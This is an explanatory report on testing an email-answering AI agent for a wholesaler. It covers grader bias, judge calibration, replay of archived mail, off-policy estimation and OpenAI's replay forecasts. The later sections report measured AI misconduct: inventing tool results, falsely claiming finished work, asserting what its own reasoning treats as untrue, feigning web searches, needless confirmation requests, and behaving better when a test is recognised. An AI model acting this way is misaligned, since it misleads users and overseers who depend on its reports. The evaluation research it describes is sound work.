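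Model graders have their own preferences. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mostly preferred emails written by models to emails written by people, even after the researchers controlled for length. The model emails may have been better, but a business can't tell whether they were from GPT-4o's choices alone. Graders can also favour whichever reply comes first. *System X* (2026), a paper about a small model for support replies, counts a comparison as a tie if the result changes when the two replies swap places.

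*System X* also used a model to grade replies one at a time on whether a support lead would send them. The grader approved only 38.7% of the human reference replies in the dataset, and 43.3% of the replies from a small untuned model. Either the reference replies or the grader was poor, and we can't tell which without human evaluation.

**A written rubric** lists yes-or-no criteria for each message. On the oat milk thread, the criteria could be that the reply asks for a photo, names order 5120, is polite, and doesn't promise a refund or include another customer's details. A rubric suits a promotion test best because it measures each reply against a fixed standard. For *DuMateBench* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, a language model drafted the criteria, people reviewed them before any agent had run, and the same criteria applied to every agent. Like the pass bar, the criteria need to be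 set before the agent runs, because a fluent reply can make a requirement seem unnecessary.

*MyPCBench* (2026) makes a separate request to the grading model for each criterion, with instructions to ignore everything else. It reports both a weighted score and whether the agent met every criterion. The second result is more useful here, because a reply that promises the refund but meets the other four criteria scores 80% and is still wrong. *EmailBench* handles this by marking some checks as critical. If any of them fails, the task fails, whatever the average.

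### Checking the judge

Grading thousands of replies by hand is slow, so most businesses will use a judge, a language model that grades the agent's output against the rubric. The judge also makes mistakes. *EmailBench* reports no comparison of its judge with human experts, so its rubric scores are hard to interpret.

To check a judge, staff grade a sample of outputs without seeing its verdicts, then compare their grades with the verdicts item by item. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which they agree, but this can make a poor judge look good when failures are rare. If 2% of replies are bad, a judge that passes everything agrees with staff 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so this judge would score 0.

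*Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 models with human graders on 1,994 items. Scores from 36 models correlated strongly with the human scores, but only 27 models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, at an average kappa of 0.80. The counts differ because correlation ignores a constant offset. A judge that scores every reply one point too high correlates perfectly with staff but passes replies they would fail. Agreement can be higher on narrow criteria. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone-operating agents, a judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of rubric criteria in 100 runs, with a kappa of 0.89.

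Even a good kappa doesn't show how many serious failures the judge misses. Suppose the agent seriously fails on 10 of the wholesaler's 1,500 order-status test messages, and the judge catches 80% of such failures. On average the judge will report 8, so the failure rate will look like 0.53% when it is really 0.67%. Staff who read the 8 reports will confirm them all and learn nothing about the other two failures. Dividing 8 by 0.8 gives the correct total, but it doesn't show which messages the judge missed.

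The judge will also flag some sound replies. If it wrongly flags 1% of them, that adds about 15 false alarms, for 23 flags in all. Staff can weed these out by reading each flagged reply. There is also a standard correction, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for model judges. Rearranged for failures, it is:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

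For the wholesaler, this gives (1.53% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%) = 0.67%, or 10 failures in 1,500.

Without the correction, a judge's score can be too high or too low. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that catches 70% of wrong answers and passes 90% of right ones. It would give an agent that is right 97% of the time a score of about 88% and one that is right half the time a score of 60%, making the two look much closer than they are.

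The catch rate has to come from hand-labelled failures, which are scarce. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, estimating accuracy to within a range of ten percentage points takes about 200 labelled answers, half of them wrong. That range is far too wide for an agent that should be right 98% of the time. A random sample of 200 of the wholesaler's replies would also contain only one or two serious failures. Staff can create more failures by editing good replies, for instance by changing a delivery date or attaching another café's invoice. A judge that misses these planted errors is unfit. Because they may be easier to spot than natural ones, a judge that catches them all still needs checking on real failures.

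The wholesaler also has to repeat the check for each new candidate, because a judge can be good at spotting one model's mistakes and bad at spotting another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured this on exam questions using Youden's J, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for another's. In one such comparison, correcting both models' scores with a single set of error rates confidently put the worse model ahead. Exam answers are very different from emails, but the wholesaler would take the same risk if it checked its judge on the incumbent's curt replies and then used it on a candidate that makes things up fluently.

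All of this concerns whether the judge agrees with people about archived messages. Nubank has examined, for its own chat agents, the separate question of whether a judge's scores track results with live customers.

### Judges in customer support

The most detailed figures, from Airbnb, show that an LLM judge can be accurate overall and still miss many errors. Wu, Zhao and colleagues had an expert auditor check summaries of 522 support cases, then compared the auditor's labels with those of a GPT-4o judge and ordinary human annotators. The judge was 93% to 97% accurate, depending on the criterion, but its recall was only 58% to 73%. The paper doesn't define recall for this test, but the other figures only make sense if it is the share of faulty summaries the judge caught.

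The human annotators did no better overall, with recall between 33% and 63%, even though each label was the majority of three passes. They did worst on whether a summary captured the promises made to the customer, which for the wholesaler would be a delivery date or a refund. They caught a third of these faults and the judge caught 58%, but only 39% of the judge's warnings on this criterion were right. The study covered summaries, not replies, and the judge is an old model, so a current one may do better. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat one quick human reading as the truth.

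Zhao and colleagues studied a different task at Airbnb. Support staff annotated replies that a model suggested, recording which of two they preferred, whether they used it, which help articles were relevant and what knowledge was missing. Human experts and a model then checked these annotations against what the staff had actually sent. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, that each kind of reviewer found for annotations made during and after a case.

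| Annotation | During: people | During: model | After: people | After: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply | 72.3 | 62.6 | 72.8 | 61.0 |
| Use of the reply | 74.2 | 76.7 | 75.2 | 75.1 |
| Relevant articles | 97.5 | 91.7 | 98.5 | 91.7 |
| Missing knowledge | 76.8 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 57.6 |

Zhao and colleagues say that the human and model scores correlate at above 0.90, and they average the two to save labour. The eight pairs of figures in the table do correlate at 0.90, but this only shows that human and model reviewers found problems with the same kinds of annotation. They may have objected to different individual annotations, and a judge for an email agent has to find the individual bad reply. The human and model scores also differ most where the task needs most judgement, by 10 to 12 points for preferences and 13 for missing knowledge recorded after the case.

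### Running the same message more than once

If an agent is right 98% of the time and each try is independent, it will be right on all eight of eight tries about 85% of the time (0.98⁸). *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) measures reliability as the share of tasks on which every repeated run succeeds.

Repeated runs of the same task are far from independent. Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of runs, and on all 20 runs for 47.5% of tasks. If every run had an independent 66.5% chance of success, it would almost never have succeeded on all 20. It handled about half the tasks dependably and had most of its failures on the rest. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, was not so far behind, succeeding on 51.7% of runs, but it succeeded on all 20 runs for only 10.9% of tasks and at least once for 89%.

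With one run per message, the wholesaler therefore can't distinguish between two possible explanations for a 2% failure rate. The agent may fail every time on the same 2% of messages, perhaps because they concern split deliveries. It then gets all eight tries right on the other 98%, and the wholesaler can route split deliveries to a clerk and promote the agent for the rest. If instead every message has a 2% chance of failing, the agent gets all eight tries right on 85% of messages, and there is no category to route to a clerk.

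Unpredictable errors are also harder to defend to customers. If two cafés receive identical leaking crates and only one gets a refund, the other may hear about it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats consistency of outcome as a quality in its own right because inconsistent approvals and denials erode trust.

Running all 3,750 test messages eight times would produce 30,000 runs to grade, so repeating only a few hundred of the messages is more practical. The wholesaler runs each message in the enriched sample ten times, and a bank-details request should pass only if all ten runs pass. Ten runs of one request still don't replace testing nine others with different wording.

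### A severity scale for the wholesaler

The remaining step is to record how bad each failure is. Four grades are enough:

| Grade | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acceptable | Any outcome that the answer key allows |
| 1 | Minor fault | Stiff wording, a needless question, a needless escalation |
| 2 | Ordinary error | A wrong delivery date, a £36 refund without the photo |
| 3 | Serious failure | One café's invoice sent to another, new bank details accepted without a check, a legal notice filed as advertising |

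A message gets the grade of its worst fault, so a polite and accurate email to the wrong café is still a 3. The grade assumes the agent's request went through, even if the surrounding software would have blocked it, because the next change to the system may remove the block.

Averaging the results would hide the difference between minor and serious failures. Suppose candidate A writes 75 clumsy replies on the 3,750 test messages and makes no other mistakes, for a score of 98%. Candidate B writes 12 clumsy replies and sends three cafés' account details to strangers, but scores 99.6%. Weighting the failures doesn't fix this. Even if each disclosure counts as 20 clumsy replies, B still does better, with 72 penalty points to A's 75. Any fixed weight implies that enough tidy emails can make up for a disclosure, and a manager who reads only the final score can't see that trade-off.

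*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for documenting how agents perform, keeps its measures separate for this kind of test and calls for setting minimum results before the runs begin. The wholesaler can do the same by setting a limit for each grade in each category of mail. It might tolerate a fair number of minor faults in order-status replies but very few wrong dates. The limit for serious failures should be zero, although a count of zero proves less when the agent has handled fewer messages.

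## What an archive can and cannot show in principle

Graders can use a rubric to establish that an agent's reply was fit to send, but not what the customer would have done after receiving it. The agent's reply was never sent, and the archive records only what followed the clerk's reply. Statisticians call this missing outcome a counterfactual, and collecting more mail of the same kind doesn't supply it.

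### A second message that no longer makes sense

In an example three-message thread, a café owner asks whether the wholesaler has barista oat milk. The clerk replies that it is out of stock and offers the standard carton today or the barista one on Friday. The owner answers, "The first one, thanks."

Suppose an agent answers the opening question instead. If it says only that barista oat milk will be back on Friday, "The first one, thanks" refers to nothing. If it offers the same two options in reverse order, the owner's message still makes sense but orders the wrong carton. An automatic test that continued the exchange anyway would grade the agent on an order the owner didn't place.

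Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Ditch the Gold Standard*, measured how often this happens when people ask a series of questions about a passage of text. In 100 recorded conversations, they replaced the recorded answers with those of the best of four models, which made 23% of the recorded questions invalid. In 44% of the invalid questions, a word such as "it" no longer referred to anything. Another 39% didn't fit the conversation, and 17% now had a different correct answer. The wholesaler can infer little about its own rate from the 23%, because the models were much weaker than today's and an email usually carries more context than a one-line question. But all three faults can occur in email.

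Testing each incoming message separately avoids these faults, but the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own replies. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of tests for conversational models, calls this static evaluation. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by simulating a user who reacts to the model's answers, though the test then depends on how realistic that user is.

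### Where the known steps end

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives a general rule for when replaying old data works. The tester must know every step between what changes and what is measured. For an image classifier, those steps are the classifier itself and the rule for scoring its labels, so a tester can run a new classifier on old pictures and get a valid error rate.

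The wholesaler can also test whether the agent asks for a photo of the leaking crates, because it has everything involved: the agent, the stubbed tools and the answer key. It can't test whether the café orders again next month in the same way, because that depends on the café owner. Bottou and colleagues, who worked on search advertising at Microsoft, had the same problem with people's clicks because they lacked an adequate description of how users behave.

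*Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) makes a similar distinction in stock control. Customer demand and prices don't depend on the buyer's decisions, so a simulation can replay them under a new ordering policy. Stock levels do depend on earlier orders, so the simulation has to recalculate them. At the wholesaler, the first emails about a broken-down lorry are like demand, since they would have arrived whoever was answering. Replies to the agent's emails are like stock levels because they depend on what the agent wrote. The wholesaler's actual stock also depends on the agent if it promises the last ten crates to the first café that asks.

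### Reusing recorded outcomes

There is a way to get real outcomes for a new system out of old records. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, developed it at Yahoo to test software that picks the featured story on the front page. They also call it replay, but it uses what real visitors did next:

1. For one group of visitors, Yahoo picks the story at random from about 20 and records whether each visitor clicks.
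2. The candidate goes through the log and picks a story for each visit.
3. If it picks the story that the visitor saw, the visit counts, with its real click or lack of one. Otherwise the test discards the visit.
4. The average over the remaining visits is the candidate's estimated click rate.

With K equally likely stories, each visit has a 1 in K chance of counting, so a test on T visits needs a log of about K × T visits. Yahoo's log of 40 million events would leave about two million. The random choice doesn't depend on the visitor, so the remaining visits are a fair sample of all visits. Li, Chu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if visits are independent and visitors' behaviour stays the same. Over ten days, the estimate was very close to the click rate on live traffic.

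The method is much harder to use with email because an agent can word a reply in countless ways and will almost never match the clerk's word for word. The wholesaler could instead count a match whenever the agent makes the same decision as the clerk, such as asking for a photo. But this treats a curt request and a friendly one as the same action, and cafés may respond to them differently.

The bigger obstacle is that nobody at the wholesaler chose at random between refunding immediately and asking for a photo. If the clerk always asks for a photo, the archive contains no immediate refunds to learn from. If the clerk makes exceptions, they have reasons. They may refund long-standing customers at once, for example, and those customers would have ordered again anyway. Immediate refunds would then look better for business than they are.

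Bottou and colleagues illustrate this with two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of 350 patients, and a less invasive procedure in 83% of another 350. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure did better overall only because doctors had mostly used it on small stones, which are easier to treat. Sorting the patients by stone size fixes the comparison, but an analyst can only sort by reasons that somebody wrote down. A clerk who was generous because the owner sounded upset on the phone probably didn't record that reason.

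*Learning What to Skip* (2026), a paper on AI workflows that leave out steps, proves a general version of the problem by constructing two worlds with identical records. Suppose the wholesaler's clerk has asked for a photo every time. In one world, cafés would be grateful for immediate refunds, while in the other, a tenth of them would start inventing leaks. Both worlds produce the same archive, so only an experiment or an outside assumption can tell them apart.

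### Importance weighting, and an action nobody took

If the old choices were random but not equally likely, importance weighting can use every record. Each outcome counts for more if the candidate is likelier than the old sender to take the action that led to it, and for less if it is less likely:

estimated outcome = (1/n) × Σ outcome × (candidate's probability of the action ÷ old sender's probability of the action)

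Suppose the wholesaler's software had chosen at random how to answer 1,000 complaints about damaged goods and recorded which cafés ordered again within a month. The candidate would immediately issue refunds for half of such complaints.

| | Ask for a photo | Refund at once |
|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 90% | 10% |
| Candidate's probability | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.56 | 5 |
| Complaints | 900 | 100 |
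| Cafés that ordered again | 720 | 90 |

The estimate is (720 × 0.56 + 90 × 5) ÷ 1,000, or about 85%. This is correct because half of the cafés would reorder at the 80% rate and half at the 90% rate.

Now suppose the clerk asked for a photo every time, and 800 of the 1,000 cafés ordered again. The archive then contains no refunds, and calculating a weight for them would require dividing by zero. The formula still gives an estimate of 40% from the photo requests (800 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000), but the right answer is still 85%. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the shortfall equals the value of the untried actions, which the formula in effect counts as zero. Rescaling the weights to average 1 gives 80%, which is just the clerk's own rate.

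Tanaka and colleagues found that even when a website always shows the same ranked list, different users click on different items, which supplies some of the missing randomness. This doesn't help with email because the customer gets only one reply.

Bottou and colleagues propose setting limits on the unknown part. The candidate takes the untried action half the time, and the share of those cafés that would order again must lie between 0% and 100%. The true overall figure is therefore between 40% and 90%, give or take sampling error. Another year of mail from the same clerk wouldn't narrow that range, but making some of the choices at random would. At Bing, they randomly varied the score an ad needed for a prominent position, on 22 million result pages over five weeks. Their estimates closely matched the results of a separate live test in which the required scores were about 18% lower. The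 randomisation caused no significant change in clicks or revenue.

The wholesaler could do the same on a small scale by randomly choosing between a refund and a replacement for claims under £10. But it can't accept new bank details at random, so the method doesn't help with the most dangerous mistakes.

There are ways to manage without recorded probabilities, but each has a weakness:

- **Estimate the probabilities from the log.** *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) does this for a coaching agent's choices of tool and style. It values each turn separately and claims no unbiased result for long conversations. Hidden reasons for the old choices would still distort the estimate.
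- **Use the incumbent's own word probabilities.** If the incumbent is a language model, the weight can compare how likely each model was to write the whole reply, as in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025). But if the candidate is twice as likely to choose each of 20 words, the weight is already about a million, and a few replies can decide the result.
- **Train a model to predict outcomes.** *Beyond IPS* (2026) takes this approach for an advertising system. The predictions can be badly wrong where a candidate does things the old system didn't, and if the error differs between candidates, the wrong one may win.

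Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) offer a more promising approach in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*. A replay shows what each model would have written, and a small randomised experiment shows how people respond to such outputs. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the two together are enough to estimate each model's value. The old log can make the estimate more precise but can't replace the experiment. The proof covers only single exchanges, such as one question and one answer, so it would not apply to a refund that takes four emails.

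### Mail that never reached the archive

Even a valid replay result applies only to the kind of mail in the archive. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, lists work missing from such records: requests users never made because the old system was slow, tasks staff diverted by hand, work rejected before it entered the queue, and difficult requests sent to another group.

All of these have counterparts at the wholesaler. A café that waited two days for its last answer may not write again. A manager may move a supplier dispute to a personal mailbox, and the spam filter may delete a genuine order. Phone calls can also introduce errors into the answer key. If a clerk settles a complaint by phone, the archive contains a complaint with no reply, and a grader who relies on sent mail may conclude that ignoring it was right.

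Mail diverted before it reaches the archive matters most if the diversion stops when the agent takes over. Suppose the archive holds 200 messages a day and the agent mishandles two of them, or 1%. The manager has also been removing two hard messages a day before anyone files them, and the agent would get one of those wrong. Once the agent receives all the mail, it mishandles three of 202 messages, or about 1.5%. If the manager keeps taking the hard messages, the 1% error rate from the replay still applies.

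The wholesaler can recover some of this mail from phone logs and forwarding records. Jarmak also suggests recording why each item took the route it did, which would let the wholesaler estimate how much harder the diverted mail is. But the wholesaler cannot reconstruct questions that customers never asked.

### What changes after promotion

Some changes would happen regardless of who answered the mail, such as the wholesaler adding a range of frozen pastries, switching carriers or raising the photo threshold again. Testing the agent on mail from a later period than the one used for tuning gives some idea of how well it copes with such changes, although next year's may be bigger.

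The agent also changes what people send, and testing it on a later period of the archive can't reveal this because the agent wasn't answering mail then either. Jarmak warns that faster work may create more demand, and that giving some requests priority may change how users label them. Cafés might ask more questions once answers arrive in two minutes, or discover that the word "solicitor" gets their message to a person. If they learn that small claims need no photo, they will probably make more of them.

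The agent's own style also affects the volume of mail. If it asks a needless question in 10% of the 80 daily order-status threads and every café answers, the wholesaler receives eight extra messages a day. That is 4% more mail, and the archive contains no messages of this kind.

Bottou and colleagues use the term "isolation assumption" for the belief that one case doesn't affect the next, and say it is true only up to a point. A search engine can earn more today by showing more ads, then lose that revenue as people learn to ignore them. The researchers recommend tracking signs of user satisfaction as well as the main measure. For the wholesaler, these might include repeat complaints and calls from customers who have just received an email.

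These effects should be small while the agent only sorts or drafts, because customers still get replies that a clerk has checked. They grow once the agent sends mail itself, so replay evidence becomes weaker at the levels of autonomy where mistakes do more harm. We can't work out from theory how large the resulting errors are. Measuring them requires comparing replay results with live results, as OpenAI has done for its chat models.

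### What a replay can still establish

A replay can still test the agent's next decision on a real message. If the wholesaler restores the records and tools as they were when the message arrived, it can check whether the agent asks for the photo. This test doesn't depend on how the customer would react. For messages later in a thread, the result depends on what the clerk had already written. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) states a similar limit on its replays of chat conversations. The effects it measures hold for the recorded user messages and don't account for how users would have adapted.

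A comparison between two candidates is also more reliable than either one's score, provided both run on the same messages. A strange week or a missing category of mail affects both, so part of the error cancels. Jarmak replayed eleven weeks of work from a fleet of coding agents, 1,286 items in all, under several scheduling rules. An elaborate rule cut the average priority-weighted completion time from 6.84 hours to 6.70, but so did simply doing high-priority work first. Jarmak had required a 15% improvement beforehand, so adopted none of the elaborate rules and avoided building something useless.

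An agent that does better on single steps may still do worse in conversation. When Li, Gao and colleagues gave each model the recorded history, GraphFlow beat BERT by 64.9 to 63.2 on a word-overlap score. When people talked to the models, BERT gave more correct answers, 82.6% against 81.0%. The gap is small and the two tests used different measures, but a wholesaler choosing between two closely matched agents should expect that live conversation could reverse their order.

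Replays are best at finding faults, because one bad reply is enough to show that a fault exists. Wang (2026), in *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents*, describes a case at Tencent involving software that rations an agent's resources, including how much of the conversation it keeps and how much it may use tools. A replay of past interactions showed that the software allowed too little tool use for coding-like tasks, even though its settings stayed within the overall limits. Wang added a rule that estimates the minimum each such task needs. On the same replay set, the share of coding tasks needing tools that got too small an allowance fell from 64.1% to 1.0%, but the estimated saving in tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, also fell, from 47.2% to 34.9%.

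The 64.1% is good evidence of a fault, but the 1.0% is weaker evidence that the repair works. Wang measured the 1.0% on the same interactions that had exposed the problem, and it counts allowances, not finished tasks. The replay only recommended settings and estimated their cost, so it couldn't show whether more tasks would have succeeded. The logs also lack the probabilities that importance weighting needs. Wang therefore doesn't claim that the repair helps in live use, and calls for a small live trial and then a controlled comparison before any wider release.

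In the same way, the wholesaler might find that its agent never opens the photos on refund threads. It can fix that immediately and check the fix on threads from customers whose mail it didn't use for tuning. But it has to run the agent on live mail to find out whether cafés then get their refunds sooner.

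## Studies that checked replay forecasts against live use

There are theoretical reasons why a replay can be wrong about live use, but measuring the error requires making a forecast, releasing the system and then counting what happens. OpenAI has published a thorough comparison of forecasts with live results for its ChatGPT models. Nubank has published a much smaller one for an agent that answers customers who ask where their bank card is, a task far closer to handling the wholesaler's mail.

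### Forecasting how often ChatGPT would misbehave

Williams and colleagues had each new ChatGPT model answer messages sent to the previous model, then used a judge to check the replies for 20 kinds of fault. Eleven concern content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment, and nine concern misconduct, such as inventing the result of a tool call. The team used the share of replies with each fault as its forecast for that fault. After the release, they ran the same judge with the same instructions on replies to real users.

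Using the same judge for the replay and live counts makes the comparison fair, but the comparison only tests whether a replay predicts the judge's verdicts in live use. If the judge misses half of all invented tool results in both settings, the forecast can look perfect even though both figures are half the true rate.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts before the release, then improved the replay software and registered revised forecasts on April 20. The model had been in use for weeks by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the live results. The main findings use the revised forecasts.

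Those forecasts were usually close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For a fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size would mean a forecast of about 15 or 7. Across 60 pairs of a model and a fault, predicted and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where an error of a factor of two counts the same for rare and common faults.

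The table shows five of the 20 faults, including the worst miss, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Claims to have finished work it hasn't | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| States as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
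| Does sums in the browser while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for invented tool results is the most useful here. The rate tripled between the two models, and the replay predicted the new rate almost exactly. The wholesaler's agent would be making the same error if it replied that an order had left the warehouse when it had never looked the order up.

Williams and colleagues also tested whether the replay could predict which faults would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing set of hard prompts, which come from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved and cover only disallowed content. In 13 cases, the live rate of a disallowed-content fault rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%).

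Three of the six misses for the hard prompts were ties on extremist content. No model had failed any of those prompts, so they couldn't show which model was worse. The gap also narrows when smaller changes are included. Across all 27 cases, the replay got the direction right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

### Last time's rate is hard to beat

A simpler forecast is that each fault will be exactly as common with the new model as with the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replay did not beat this forecast overall. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising the live count would be if the forecast were right. The replay scored better on 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse. Their preregistered test gave p = 0.66, which is no evidence of an improvement.

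This makes the correlation of 0.91 less impressive. Some faults are a hundred times as common as others with every model, so any forecast that gets the rough order right will correlate strongly with the live rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a log-scale correlation with the live rates of about 0.88 for the replay forecast and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses the GPT-5.2 rates.

The replay did better where behaviour had changed. Its forecast was closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 faults whose live rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues think this is because GPT-5.4 behaves much like GPT-5.2 in many respects, while the replay has a fixed bias that matters most when little changes. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change. If a replay predicts that a fault's rate will triple, the wholesaler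 should investigate, but a predicted change of 20% could easily come from the replay itself.

The replay also estimated the rates better than the hard prompts did for 6 of 9 faults (p = 0.047), but this evidence is weaker because the team revised the analysis after seeing the live results. It found and corrected a programming error that had made the hard prompts look worse than they were. It also corrected a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate that had favoured the replay in the comparison with old rates. Williams and colleagues say the result against the hard prompts should not count as confirmed. The forecasts registered before the release did not clearly beat either the hard prompts (p = 0.13) or the old rates (p = 0.64).

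### Test-environment error

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, OpenAI's term for a model using its browser tool to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched the web. The fault first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a replay with that model would have revealed it before release. For GPT-5.4, however, the replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using the old rate as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of three.

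To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period in service. The same method would work for the wholesaler. Suppose a replay on last quarter's mail predicts wrong delivery dates in 1% of replies, but the live rate is 2.4%. The wholesaler then replays the agent on the messages it has just handled live and finds wrong dates in 1.2% of replies.

The rise from 1% to 1.2% comes from the mail, which has become slightly harder. Chance aside, the rise from 1.2% to 2.4% comes from differences between the replay and the live system, because the mail and the agent are the same for both figures. This is called test-environment error. Perhaps the real order lookup sometimes times out and the stubbed one never does.

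For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the test environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was running the replay through different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since fixed. They also found that errors from the environment and from older conversations can partly cancel each other, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove the test environment is realistic.

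The GPT-5.4 forecast used conversations that were only two or three months old. Forecasts from much older conversations are less accurate. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection recorded in 2023 and 2024. The results still roughly showed which faults were common, with a correlation of 0.65 across five models. For three of those models, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT conversations.

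The WildChat forecasts were worst for the faults most relevant to an email agent. Sheahan and Carroll identify six faults closely tied to tool use, including invented tool results and false claims of finished work. Forecast errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short exchanges without tools, so a model has few chances to commit these faults. A vendor's test score on other companies' email could mislead the wholesaler in the same way if those companies' agents had less to look up than the wholesaler's.

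### Comparing one replay with another

Running the candidate and the incumbent on the same messages cancels part of the replay's error when their rates are compared. In ChatGPT, the live rate of harassment rose from 56 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 63.4 with GPT-5.4. The replay rates were 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, which suggested almost no change. Comparing GPT-5.4's replay rate with GPT-5.2's live rate would have been much less accurate, suggesting a fall of about a third.

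OpenAI now makes this comparison in its models' safety reports. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares replays of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and predicts about the same amount of disallowed content overall. It also compares GPT-5.5's replay with its live record, which gives a median test-environment error of 1.2-fold. OpenAI used the method again in September for GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol.

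The GPT-5.6 report includes no check of the earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because OpenAI had since changed its replay software too much for a fair comparison. The wholesaler can avoid this problem by keeping the version of the replay that produced each forecast until it has compared that forecast with live results.

Replaying the current version alongside the new one doesn't help if the replay distorts their results differently. For example, if the simulated lookup never times out, the replay hides the mistakes of an agent that invents a date when a lookup fails, but makes no difference to one that asks a clerk for help. The comparison could then favour the worse agent.

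### Making simulated tools convincing

Tools are the hardest part of a test environment to reproduce because their responses depend on systems that keep changing. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the response to each tool call, working with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

They tested the result by showing another model two endings to the same task, one real and one simulated, in random order. The model had to pick the real one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the simulated ending half the time. It did so only 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had no help, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had four aids. Each aid helped on its own, and the benefits seemed to add up. All four have counterparts at the wholesaler:

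| Aid for the tool simulator | Counterpart at the wholesaler |
|---|---|
| The original run of the same task | Lookups that an earlier agent made for the same message |
| The code as it stood at the time, in an isolated copy | The order database restored to the date of the message |
| Past tool calls and answers from other tasks | A log of what the order system returned for other orders |
| Read-only access to network services | Read-only access to the carrier's tracking service |

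The original run also shows which tool calls failed. Those failures are worth reproducing because, according to Williams and colleagues, unexpected tool failures often lead to misconduct. A clerk's screen leaves no record of failed lookups, so the wholesaler should make a few fail on purpose in its first replay.

A convincing answer can still contradict the archive, and the model that compares endings may not detect this. Some evidence suggests that the simulated tasks also produced realistic behaviour. When the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own Codex tasks, its misconduct rates were close to those in live use. However, the team used only tasks for which it had the complete code, and it published forecasts for GPT-5.5 on these tasks without live results to compare them with.

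### Whether the model recognises the test

A model may behave better when it realizes it is being tested, which would inflate its score. OpenAI reports that this awareness has influenced the results of tests for misconduct.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete conversations and label each as real use or a test. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of conversations from ordinary tests. The ordinary tests were easy to spot from their exam-style questions or requests to write a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved people trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

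A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. The model mentioned being in a test of its conduct in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of tests designed to reveal misconduct. It reasoned about how someone might be checking its work in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of those tests. On all three measures, the replay results were within a factor of 2.6 of those from real use.

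Genuine past mail therefore has a clear advantage over invented test messages. Simulated tools can still reveal the test to the model, though the effect may be complicated. In an online discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues, one contributor says that models sometimes suspect a test, even in real use, when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. The contributor thinks this explains why models suspected a test slightly less often in replays without simulated tools.

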